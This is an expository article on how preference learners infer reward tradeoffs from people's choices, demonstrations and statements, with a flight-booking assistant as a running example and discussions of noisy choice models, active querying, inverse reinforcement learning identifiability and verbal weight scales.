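# Conveying reward tradeoffs to preference learners through actions and through language

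## Rewards, features and the two ways of conveying them

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their behaviour, their words or both. Engineers build such systems because they find it hard to write a rule in advance that ranks every possible outcome the way the user would. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys what learners have used instead of a hand-written rule: demonstrations, comparisons between two options, spoken instructions, a push that moves a robot out of the way, and even the moment someone switches the machine off.

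Much of what a learner has to learn concerns tradeoffs, meaning how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Almost everyone prefers cheap flights to expensive ones and direct flights to connecting ones, so learning that a particular customer does too helps little. The learner has to find out which flight she wants when the direct one costs more. People reveal such tradeoffs when they choose, and they can also talk about them, but the two channels may not convey them equally well.

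For example, a traveller whose flights are booked by a software assistant might value avoiding a stop at $140. At first she can pick flights herself or tell the assistant what she likes, but later it must book without asking. The assistant therefore needs to learn more than which flight she wants today, because future flights will combine prices and stops in ways she has never commented on. If it estimates the value of avoiding a stop at $60, it will book a connecting flight when the direct one costs between $60 and $140 more, even though she would rather pay for the direct one. If it estimates $220, it will overspend on direct flights that cost between $140 and $220 more.

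### The reward function

A reward function is a rule that scores options, and the best option is the one with the highest score. The usual rule is a weighted sum. Each option x has features, measurable properties such as price or number of stops, and φ(x) is the list of their values. Each feature has a weight, the number that one unit of it adds to or takes from the reward. Then

r(x) = w · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

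where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose the traveller's weights are −1 for every $100 of fare and −1.4 for every stop. A nonstop flight at $420 scores −4.2. A one-stop flight at $300 scores −3 for the fare and −1.4 for the stop, or −4.4 in total, so she prefers the nonstop. At $460 the nonstop would score −4.6, and she would prefer the one-stop flight. Her preference flips when the fares differ by $140. This figure is the weight on stops divided by the weight on fare, and a tradeoff in this sense is a ratio of two weights.

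The absolute size of the weights doesn't affect which option is best. Multiplying both of the traveller's weights by ten changes the two flights' scores to −42 and −44, but it doesn't change which flight scores higher, in this pair or any other. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking either, because only the differences between scores matter. The ratios between the weights and the sign of one weight determine the ranking. The sign is needed because reversing every sign would keep the ratios but reverse the ranking.

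Economists have long treated these ratios as the main thing to learn from choices. Small and Verhoef (2007) write in *The Economics of Urban Transportation* that they are often the most meaningful result of a statistical model of choice. The leading example is the value of time, which is the weight on an hour of travel divided by the weight on a dollar of cost. Carson (2019) pointed out that if the data don't rule out a weight on cost close to zero, the ratio may be arbitrarily large and its standard error is undefined. For example, the fare hardly matters to a traveller whose employer pays for every ticket, so no sum of money expresses how much she dislikes a stop.

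A weighted sum can represent some nonlinear preferences. Small and Verhoef add the square of travel time as a feature, so an extra hour can count for more on a long journey than on a short one while the score remains a sum. A weighted sum does assume that the list of features is complete. If the traveller cares about legroom and the list omits it, no choice of weights will capture what she wants.

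### Doing and saying

The traveller can convey her weights through actions or through language, and each channel comes in two forms.

A demonstration is an action, or a sequence of actions, that the learner uses as evidence of the reward function. For example, a user might book a $420 nonstop flight on an airline's website while the assistant records the purchase. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such behaviour. The assistant can also prompt a choice by displaying a menu of three flights and having the user tap one.

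For Jeon and colleagues, menu choices and demonstrations differ in whether the set of options is explicit. A menu lists the options, so the learner knows what the person turned down. With a demonstration, the learner has to assume a set, perhaps every flight that day or perhaps only those on the first page of results. A demonstration lets the person search over far more options than anyone could display, but the learner may get the set wrong. If the $300 connecting flight had sold out before the traveller looked, her booking is no evidence that she would pay $120 to avoid a stop.

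*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) divides language into instructions and descriptions. An instruction names an action, such as "Book the 9:40 nonstop." The paper treats it as a partial policy, which specifies what to do when that flight is available but not in other cases. A description gives information about the reward function, such as "I hate changing planes" or "I'd pay $140 to avoid a stop." In the paper's formal model, which is about picking mushrooms, a description gives the value of a single feature on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, such as "blue is worth −2."

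Real requests often identify a particular option and give evidence of a more general preference. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), pairs of paid volunteers played a customer and a booking assistant. One customer typed "one stop that is short", which identified a flight on the screen and was also evidence of a preference that would apply to other flights.

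A learner can score an action such as choosing a flight, because the flight has a fare and a number of stops. An utterance has no such features, so Jeon and colleagues require a grounding, a rule that connects each utterance to options. For example, "a nonstop, please" might stand for all the nonstop flights available, each equally likely. A description can also give information about the weights directly. The literal listener of Sumers and colleagues, a learner that takes an utterance at its fixed meaning, discards every set of weights that would make the utterance false. A pragmatic listener also reasons about why the speaker chose those words, as people routinely do. People who hear "I ate some of the cookies" conclude that some are left, because a speaker who had finished them would have said "all".

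### From evidence to probabilities

One action or sentence rarely settles the weights, so a learner keeps probabilities over many candidate weights and revises them as evidence comes in. For this it needs a model of how a person with given weights would behave. A model in which people always take the best option is fragile, since a single careless tap would rule out the true weights for good. The common remedy is the noisy choice model, which makes better options more likely but never certain. The probability that a person with weights w picks option x from menu M is

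P(x | w, M) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(y)), with the sum over every option y in M.

The non-negative number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. With β at 5, the traveller choosing between the $420 nonstop and the $300 connecting flight takes the nonstop 73% of the time, because the two scores are only 0.2 apart. If the nonstop cost $320, she would take it more than 99% of the time. On this model, mistakes are most common when two options are almost equally good.

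The exponential is convenient, but it can also be derived from assumptions about how people choose. Small and Verhoef give the derivation that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1973. It adds to each option's reward a random term for everything the researcher has not measured. If those terms are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. In Jeon and colleagues' derivation, the learner assumes only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. The formula remains a standard choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

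β and the weights enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a traveller with strong feelings from one who chooses with care. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) describes the same ambiguity across a population, where people whose choices depend largely on things outside the model show smaller weights on everything inside it. This ambiguity doesn't affect the tradeoff between two features, because the tradeoff is the ratio of their weights and β cancels.

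Bayes' rule turns an observed choice into revised probabilities:

P(w | x, M) ∝ P(x | w, M) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to the weights w before the choice, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the probability it gives them afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner computes the right-hand side for every candidate w and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the assistant considers only three values for avoiding a stop, starts with all three equally likely, and already knows β and the weight on fare. It then sees the traveller choose the $420 nonstop over the $300 connecting flight.

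| Value of avoiding a stop | Prior | Probability of this choice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 33% | 5% | 3% |
| $140 | 33% | 73% | 41% |
| $220 | 33% | 99% | 56% |

The low value now has almost no probability. The other two are still plausible, and the assistant now gives more probability to the wrong one, because a person who would pay $220 is more likely to make this choice than one who would pay $140. The posterior becomes the prior for the next observation, and since each update is a multiplication, the order of the observations doesn't matter. The assistant learns from words in the same way, using the probability of the utterance instead of the probability of the choice.

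Researchers now also use this scheme to evaluate language models. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight task from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025). In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, described by departure time, duration, stops and price, and then sees which flight the user prefers. Language models without special training do this poorly. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two trained versions of one small model, Gemma-2 9B. The version trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes, matched that assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared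 with 69% for the version trained on users' true choices.

### The conjecture

The assistant could learn the tradeoff that the choice in the table left unsettled from a single sentence, such as "I'd pay $140 to avoid a stop". There would be little reason to watch people choose if they knew their own numbers and stated them like that, but Lin and colleagues noticed that even the volunteers who tried to describe their preferences in full left the tradeoffs between features ambiguous.

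Their learner used both the wording of each request and the flight it referred to, and the flights contributed more as requests accumulated. This led them to conjecture that actions might help even more in more complex domains, because actions provide "fine-grained information about reward values and tradeoff boundaries" that is harder to put precisely into language. A tradeoff boundary is the point at which a preference flips, which for the traveller is a fare gap of $140. She may never have thought of that number, but her bookings at gaps of $120 and $160 would show that her preference flips somewhere between them.

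The conjecture holds that actions convey tradeoffs more precisely than words do, and that this advantage grows as a domain gains features and possible actions. The first claim could be true without the second. Actions might convey the tradeoff between a flight's price and its number of stops more precisely than words, but lose some of that advantage in a larger domain, because a choice between flights that differ in ten respects doesn't show which of the ten decided it.

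Lin and colleagues said this "might" be true, but their study did not test it. Every game had eight features and menus of three flights, so scale never varied. The learner never saw customers click on a flight and had to work out from their words which one they meant. The weights came from a set of five values between −1 and 1, so any two features that mattered either mattered equally or one mattered twice as much as the other. That is a far coarser distinction than the one between $140 and $120.

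Three questions remain. Why might the conjecture hold, when a choice only picks among options and a sentence can contain a number? Does it hold with longer menus and more features? And how should a learner use both channels when a person can choose and talk? Some designers already assume an answer to the third question. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to establish which features matter to a robot's user and demonstrations to set their weights, which makes sense only if actions are the better guide to tradeoffs.

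## How a choice pins down a tradeoff

A person's choice between two priced options sets limits on what she would pay for the one she prefers, even if she never names a figure. Suppose the assistant knows only that the traveller dislikes both paying and changing planes, and assume for now that she never makes a mistake. She takes a $300 nonstop flight over a $200 flight with one stop, so avoiding the stop must be worth more than the extra $100 to her. On another trip she takes a $250 one-stop flight over a $450 nonstop, so avoiding a stop must be worth less than $200.

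The assistant can narrow this range fastest by showing pairs whose fare gap is in the middle of it. With her true value at $140, three more pairs give the following results.

| Fare gap | Her choice | Value of avoiding a stop |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Nonstop | More than $100 |
| $200 | One stop | $100 to $200 |
| $150 | One stop | $100 to $150 |
| $125 | Nonstop | $125 to $150 |
| $137.50 | Nonstop | $137.50 to $150 |

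Each of the last three choices halves the range, so it ends up $12.50 wide. Ten such choices would narrow a $100 range to about ten cents. Badly placed pairs narrow the range much less. If the three extra pairs had gaps of $20, $50 and $90, she would take the nonstop every time and the assistant would learn nothing new.

### Longer menus

A choice from a longer menu can set both limits at once. Suppose every stop bothers the traveller equally, and she sees four flights: a nonstop at $500, one stop at $320, two stops at $220 and three stops at $180. She picks the flight with one stop. By refusing the nonstop, she accepted a stop to save $180, so avoiding a stop is worth less than $180 to her. By refusing the two-stop flight, she paid $100 to avoid a second stop, so avoiding a stop is worth more than $100 to her. Refusing the three-stop flight shows only that she would pay $140 to avoid two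 stops, or $70 each, which the assistant can already infer from the $100 limit.

After a single choice, the range runs from $100 to $180. The options on either side of the chosen one set its ends, so options closer together would give a narrower range. Unlike the number of stops, journey time need not be a whole number. On a hypothetical route, a flight of t hours costs 600 − 100t + 5t² dollars, so fares fall from $505 for one hour to $100 for ten. A traveller who values an hour at $40 takes the six-hour flight, which costs $180.

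| Spacing between flights | Next shorter flight | Next longer flight | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $225 | $145 | $35 to $45 |
| 30 minutes | $201.25 | $161.25 | $37.50 to $42.50 |
| 6 minutes | $184.05 | $176.05 | $39.50 to $40.50 |

As the spacing shrinks, the range narrows toward $40, the slope of the price curve at six hours. This slope is the rate at which a slightly longer flight saves money. A single choice from a continuous menu would reveal the tradeoff exactly.

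This works only because the price curve bends. If every extra hour of travel saved $30, a traveller who values an hour at $40 would take the shortest flight available, and the assistant would learn only that she values an hour at more than $30. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) reports a similar result. In its experiment, 76 Berkeley undergraduates each divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student 50 times. The exchange rate changed from one decision to the next but was fixed within each decision, so the possible divisions formed a straight line. Two students always put every token where the exchange rate made the total largest, and 20 always kept everything. Each of those choices sets a limit on how the student weighs the other person's tokens against their own, but doesn't give the exact figure.

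A straight menu reveals more when a person's preferences are curved, for example when each further token matters less to her than the last. She then picks the point partway along the line where the exchange rate matches her own tradeoff. Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, give this as an advantage of budget lines over the pairs of options that experimenters had mostly used. They analyse the choices with revealed preference methods, which economists developed to infer preferences from purchases without assuming a weighted sum. Sidney Afriat showed in 1967 that some well-behaved preference explains a finite set of purchases as long as they don't form a cycle, roughly one that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Hal Varian later used linear inequalities to find the tightest limits that such purchases place on a person's tradeoffs. Choi and colleagues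 warn that a handful of choices is a weak test of consistency, because even random choices will probably look consistent.

Adding options to a menu doesn't always make it more informative. Suppose the airline adds ten flights to the list of four, and each new flight has at least two stops and costs more than $320. Anyone who prefers lower fares and fewer stops would prefer the $320 one-stop flight to any of them, whatever her tradeoff between the two, so the menu of fourteen flights is no more informative than the menu of four.

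### Each rejected option gives an inequality

The same reasoning covers any number of features. If a person with weights w picks option x and rejects option y, then x must score at least as high as y:

w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0

A choice from a menu of n options gives n − 1 of these inequalities. For the four flights, list the fare in hundreds of dollars and then the number of stops, so that the chosen flight is (3.2, 1). Subtracting each rejected flight from it gives:

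- Nonstop: −1.8 w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
- Two stops: w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0
- Three stops: 1.4 w₁ − 2 w₂ ≥ 0

With the fare weight w₁ set to −1, the first two inequalities put the stop weight between −1.8 and −1, which is again the range from $100 to $180. Her choice also shows that she doesn't enjoy paying more, which the assistant had assumed. Adding the first two inequalities gives −0.8 w₁ ≥ 0, so w₁ cannot be positive.

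Each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary through zero. The boundary is a line for two features, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more. The weights that satisfy every inequality form a cone with its tip at zero, because multiplying a set of weights by a positive number never breaks an inequality. Each new choice can remove part of the cone, which narrows the range of possible tradeoffs.

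Market researchers have used this picture for decades in conjoint analysis, a method in which respondents choose among product descriptions so that a company can estimate what each feature is worth to them. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, cap the size of the weights, which turns the cone into a closed region with flat sides. They contrast choices with questions about how much better one product is than another. Each answer gives an equation instead of an inequality, so it reduces the region by one dimension. After enough questions, though, no weights satisfy all the equations.

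### How much one choice can carry

A menu of n options has n possible outcomes, so a choice from it carries at most log₂ n bits of information on average. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and each additional bit requires doubling the number of options. A choice among 1,024 flights therefore carries at most ten bits, the same as ten choices between well-chosen pairs.

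A menu reaches this limit only if the learner considers every outcome equally likely in advance and the person answers without error. Suppose the assistant initially considers any value from $0 to $400 equally likely. The traveller then has a 55% chance of taking the $500 nonstop, 20% the $320 one-stop, 15% the two-stop and 10% the three-stop. Her choice from this menu conveys 1.7 bits on average instead of two. Fares of $700, $400, $200 and $100 would make the four outcomes equally likely and reach the full two bits. A single choice can convey more than the average. If she picks the $320 flight, the range shrinks from $400 to $80, which is 2.3 bits of information.

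By the same measure, a sentence stating her value to the nearest dollar carries about 8.6 bits, since it picks out one of 400 possibilities. The assistant would need her choices on at least nine pairs to learn as much. The argument for learning from actions therefore can't rest on how much information a choice could carry in principle.

A person giving a demonstration chooses from far more options than any menu offers, so a demonstration can convey more information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan et al., 2019) describes comparisons between two options as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. Its learner therefore uses demonstrations to rule out most of the possible weights, then asks for comparisons to narrow down the rest.

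### When people sometimes err

So far the traveller has never made a mistake. Under the noisy choice model, the probability that she picks option a over option b is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · Δφ)), where Δφ = φ(a) − φ(b).

Plotting this probability against the difference in score gives an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which passes through 50% where the two options tie. With β at 5, the traveller gives the five answers in the first table with probabilities of 88%, 95%, 62%, 68% and 53%. Her answer to the final question, where the gap is $137.50, is almost random. She would give all five answers only about 19% of the time.

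If the learner treats each answer as certain, one mistake cuts the true weights out of the region. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia point out in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007) that the estimate can then get no closer to the true weights than the boundary of the wrong side. Their remedy, which is simpler than the noisy choice model, assumes that respondents pick the best product with a fixed probability and otherwise choose among the others with equal probability.

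Statisticians measure what a noisy choice reveals with Fisher information, which captures how sensitive the probability of a choice is to the weights. If the person picks a, the logarithm of that probability changes with the weights at the rate β(1 − p)Δφ. If she picks b, the rate is −βpΔφ. Squaring these rates and averaging them over the two outcomes gives

I(w) = β² p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Here Δφ Δφᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i, column j is the difference on feature i times the difference on feature j. The matrices for separate choices add together, and the inverse of their sum approximates the variance of the best estimate from many choices.

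The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, so for given feature differences a near-tie reveals the most. If the assistant already knows β and the weight on fare, a choice between a nonstop and a one-stop flight carries 6.25 units of information about the weight on stops when the fares differ by $140, which is a near-tie. At a gap of $20 it carries only 0.06, about a hundredth as much. The traveller would almost certainly pay $20 to avoid a stop whether she valued it at $100 or $200, so that choice hardly distinguishes the two values.

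Noise also slows the improvement in precision. Without errors, each well-placed question would have halved the range. With them, the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is about $40 divided by the square root of the number of near-ties. It is $10 after 16 near-ties, and reducing it to $5 takes another 48.

Noise does make it useful to repeat a question, because how often a traveller picks an option shows how strongly she prefers it. A traveller who never erred would give the same answer every time. If a noisy traveller takes the nonstop 73% of the time when it costs $120 more and 27% of the time when it costs $160 more, the assistant can place the even point halfway between, at $140.

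These percentages also show how quickly her choices shift as the gap grows. That rate depends only on the product of β and the weights, so researchers fix the scale by convention. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), for example, limits the length of the weight vector to at most 1. Researchers can't estimate the size of that product from a pair that ties exactly, because the pair stays tied when all the weights double. This is one reason why the most informative questions are close to balanced but not exactly balanced, a result that Toubia, Hauser and Garcia cite.

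### Choosing what to ask

If some pairs of options are a hundred times as informative as others, a learner gains a lot by choosing which pairs to ask about. Toubia, Hauser and Simester designed each question from the respondent's previous answers. Their method finds the region of weights that fit those answers, then builds options so that the respondent's next choice will split the region through the middle, across its longest direction. Splitting it through the middle makes the possible answers about equally likely, and splitting it across the longest direction tests the combination of weights the learner is least sure about.

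The method was tested on simulated respondents, who each answered 16 questions with four products apiece. The weights were then estimated by pooling information across respondents. When respondents answered accurately and had similar tastes, the weights from adaptive questions correctly predicted 76% of new choices, compared with 75% for random questions and 67% for a standard fixed design. When respondents were error-prone but still similar, the fixed design did slightly better than the adaptive questions, at 44% against 42%, so adapting questions to earlier answers helped only when those answers were reliable.

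*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to robots. People find it hard to demonstrate aggressive driving or the motion of an arm with many joints, and they also struggle to score such behaviour with a number. So the system shows a person two possible trajectories and asks which she prefers. It generates each pair to remove as much probability as possible from the candidate weights. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) restates this rule as choosing the pair that maximises the smaller of the amounts of probability its two possible answers would remove. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the system picks one question at a time. In simulated driving, it learned faster than methods that did not select their questions.

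Removing probability is a flawed goal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with identical options fully satisfies the rule. Suppose the assistant shows the traveller the same flight twice. Whatever her weights are, she picks each copy half the time, so Bayes' rule halves the probability of every candidate. That is the most probability a pair can guarantee to remove, but once the assistant rescales the probabilities to add up to one, they are the same as before. The method had worked in practice because the software searching for the best question usually settled on a more useful one.

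The questions it settled on could still be too hard. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed between 0 and 10 metres per second seems equally likely. The question that splits the range in half is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and she can't tell those apart. They proposed picking the question with the highest information gain:

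information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidate weights. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person finds easy to give. A question with identical options scores zero, because the person is as uncertain as the learner.

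The previous section's three candidate values for avoiding a stop were $60, $140 and $220. The assistant can separate $60 from the other two by offering a choice between a nonstop flight and a one-stop flight that costs $100 less, or between a nonstop and a three-stop flight that costs $300 less. With β at 5, the first question yields 0.56 bits and the second 0.90. Both test whether avoiding a stop is worth more than $100 to the traveller, but the flights in the second differ more in value to her, so she rarely picks the worse one if her value is $60 or $140. Near-ties are still useful, because once the assistant has narrowed the value down to a few dollars, every question that separates the remaining candidates is close to a tie for her.

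*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two rules with simulated users and with people, some of whom taught a physical robot arm. In simulation, information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially to early questions. Bıyık and colleagues also suggest assigning each question a penalty, such as for the user's time, and stopping when no remaining question yields more information than its penalty.

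Learning more about the weights doesn't always improve decisions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites work showing that choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal. It also cites an alternative based on regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. If fare differences on a traveller's routes never exceed $200, an assistant has little reason to ask whether avoiding a stop is worth $300 or $350 to them.

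### Different rewards, same behaviour

A learner that only watches can't choose the menus, a problem researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied since the field began. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned to demonstrations because it is hard to write down exactly how the aims of a task like driving should trade off. But behaviour may not settle those tradeoffs either. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified as a key issue that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

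*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three reasons why behaviour can fail to identify a reward function. First, a reward function that gives every action the same score makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the person did. In the cone of weights, this is the tip, where every weight is zero. Second, rescaling a reward function leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, but it doesn't affect tradeoffs. Third, two reward functions that differ by more than scale may make the same action optimal in every situation the learner has seen.

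The noisy choice model removes the first cause. A person who scored everything equally would choose at random, so a clear pattern in her choices rules out that reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues on similar grounds that the constant-reward example has misled researchers into thinking rewards can never be identified. The serious problem is that different tradeoffs can produce the same behaviour.

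Suppose every one-stop flight the traveller sees also takes two hours longer than the nonstop. Her choices then show how much she would pay to avoid the stop and the extra two hours combined, but the assistant can't tell how much of that sum is for each. More bookings of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't help divide it. To separate the two amounts, the assistant would need to see her choose when the options include a one-stop flight with a quick connection or a slow nonstop flight.

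Sequences of decisions add another ambiguity, because a step may be attractive in itself or for what it leads to. A traveller who drives to a distant airport may enjoy the drive, or she may want the cheap flights from there. Even perfect knowledge of someone's optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. But *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in one class of problems, watching two agents with the same reward can determine it up to a constant, provided that their actions have different consequences or that they discount future rewards at different rates. In the example, the assistant could watch what the traveller does once the cheap flights have ended.

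How much of this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do next. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learner often doesn't need to find the one true reward, because every reward that fits the evidence may lead to the same outcome. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets a stricter standard. It treats two rewards as equivalent only if they make the same behaviour optimal in every possible task, which no single task can establish.

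If the traveller flies only on routes where a nonstop costs up to $50 extra, she will always book the nonstop, and a thousand bookings will show only that avoiding a stop is worth more than $50 to her. An assistant that guesses $60 and one that guesses $220 will both choose the right flights on those routes, but they will choose differently on the first route where the price gap is $100. Sadigh and colleagues cite this dependence on the situations seen in training as a reason to let the system choose its own questions. The assistant can show her a made-up pair of flights with a $100 gap and ask which she would take, without waiting for such a route to come up.

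## What words convey about a reward, and where the numbers get lost

If no route on sale has a $100 fare gap, an assistant that learns from choices has to make one up, but a traveller can talk about flights that aren't on the screen. "Overnight flights ruin my week" covers options no menu has shown her, and "I hate changing planes" applies to every flight she books. Each statement also identifies one feature and whether she likes or dislikes it, whereas an assistant that only saw her book a flight would have to work out whether she chose it for the price, the departure time or the airline. But neither statement includes an amount, so the assistant can't work out a tradeoff from them.

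### Turning comments into weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a learner that estimates weights from whatever a person happens to type. It splits each comment into a sentiment, which is a number for how positive or negative the comment is, and target features, which are what the comment is about. It then looks for weights that explain the sentiment:

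ζ = w · f + noise

Here ζ is the sentiment and f lists how much each feature is involved. This is a linear regression, and it resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the weights are fit to what the person said instead of what she did.

The learner fills in f differently for different kinds of comment. If the assistant has just booked a flight and the traveller types "Good job", the comment is about all the features of that flight. "You should have taken the 9:40" is about the features of the 9:40 flight. With "I don't like stops", the traveller names the feature directly.

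To collect real comments, the researchers paired 208 paid participants in a ten-round game. In each round, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other player, the teacher, could see the values and sent messages afterwards. A shape's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its outline determined by how much. In one version, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles only 1 to 3, so a learner that understood only the colours would know that pink shapes were good but not how good each one was.

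Teachers praised or criticised the robot's last move in 63% of rounds and described the shapes in 34%. They named a better move in only 6%, probably because spelling out the best route is harder than describing what to look for. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as their partners improved.

The researchers then paired 148 new teachers with three software learners. The "literal" learner measured sentiment with VADER, a tool designed for social media posts. The "pragmatic" learner added two assumptions: a feature mentioned without evaluation is good, and features nobody mentions are not worth collecting. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the games between people. On average, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the available points, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they saw their score after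 each round. In a separate test on comments drawn from many teachers, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% from descriptions alone, compared with 50.4% from praise and criticism.

These scores measure points collected, so they don't show how closely the learners recovered the ratios between weights. The design of the literal and pragmatic learners suggests that they would have struggled to. VADER rates tone on a scale from −1 to 1, which the researchers multiplied by 30. "The light-blue squares are high valued" came out at +13. The learner starts with an estimate of zero for each weight, with a variance of 25, and assumes a noise variance of ½. After that one comment, its estimate for light-blue squares is therefore

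13 × 25 / (25 + ½) = 12.7

Objects in the game were worth at most 10 points. If a teacher described a two-point shape enthusiastically, the learner could give it more weight than a nine-point shape described calmly.

The features also lose magnitude. The researchers rescaled f to add up to one so that every kind of comment would count equally. As a result, "Good job" has the same effect whether the robot has collected one pink square or five. Because the pragmatic learner assigns a sentiment of +15 to any comment with a neutral tone, "pink squares, 9 points" and "pink squares, 2 points" would also have the same effect.

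In the game, every feature was a type of object to collect, but a flight's features have different units. Suppose the traveller types "I hate high fares" and "I hate stops", and both get the same negative score. The learner will then give one unit of fare the same weight as one stop. Avoiding a stop will appear to be worth $100 to the traveller if the engineer recorded fares in hundreds of dollars, but $1 if the engineer recorded them in dollars.

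A modern language model can read a dollar figure in a sentence that VADER would have treated as neutral, but this helps only if the speaker gives a figure.

### What a sentence can state

"I prefer fewer stops but price matters" is true of anyone who dislikes both stops and high fares. The assistant already assumed the speaker dislikes both, so a literal listener learns nothing about the tradeoff between them. Other sentences can specify that tradeoff as precisely as the speaker likes.

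| What she types | Value of avoiding a stop |
|---|---|
| "I prefer fewer stops but price matters." | More than $0 |
| "I'd pay $100 to avoid a stop, maybe more." | At least $100 |
| "It's worth somewhere between $100 and $180 to me." | $100 to $180 |
| "I would pay up to $140 to avoid a stop." | $140 |

The third sentence gives the same range as her choice from the menu of four flights in the previous section, and the fourth gives a figure that no finite number of choices could establish exactly. So language can express a tradeoff precisely. If people rarely use it that way, it must be because they don't know the figure, describe it vaguely, or don't make the effort.

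Part of the loss clearly comes from teachers saving effort. The teachers in the robot game earned a bonus that depended on their partner's score, and they could type as much as they wanted. Many still sent messages like "top left" or "pink circles", leaving their partners to guess that these were good. The roles of vagueness and self-knowledge are harder to judge from a chat log, but decision analysts have studied both for decades because their work involves asking people to state weights.

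### What "strongly more important" means

In the analytic hierarchy process, Thomas Saaty's method for analyzing complex decisions such as energy policy, people compare features two at a time and say whether one is "slightly", "strongly" or "extremely" more important than the other. The method converts each phrase into a whole number from one to nine and treats that number as the ratio of the two features' weights.

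Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, tested what people mean by such phrases. Participants adjusted the heights of bars on a screen to show the ratio they had in mind. They also used the phrases to compare the areas of differently shaped figures, for which the correct ratios can be calculated. The meaning of a phrase varied between people and with the other items in the comparison, so a learner that knew how a speaker used "strongly" in one comparison couldn't rely on that meaning in the next. Some other scales for converting the phrases to numbers gave more accurate estimates than the usual one-to-nine scale.

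One alternative is the balanced scale, which Salo and Hämäläinen designed to spread weights evenly. If two weights add up to 100%, raising their ratio from 1 to 2 lifts the larger weight from 50% to 67%, but raising it from 8 to 9 lifts that weight only from 89% to 90%. The balanced scale uses ratios that lift the larger weight by five percentage points each step, so the two scales give very different numbers for the same words.

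The following table shows how often people chose each phrase under each scale, leaving out the unnamed steps between phrases. The figures come from an Internet experiment reported in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997). Participants in the experiment made up their own options and features.

| Phrase | Ratio, usual scale | Ratio, balanced scale | Use, usual scale | Use, balanced scale |
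|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally important | 1 | 1 | 7% | 6% |
| Slightly more important | 3 | 1.5 | 19% | 14% |
| Strongly more important | 5 | 2.33 | 22% | 18% |
| Very strongly more important | 7 | 4 | 13% | 19% |
| Extremely more important | 9 | 9 | 6% | 7% |

Changing the scale shifted people's answers somewhat towards stronger phrases, but far less than it would have if they had been matching phrases to ratios. To express a ratio of five, they would then have picked "strongly" on the usual scale and something beyond "very strongly" on the balanced one. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) concludes that people generally fail to grasp how the phrases relate to the numbers.

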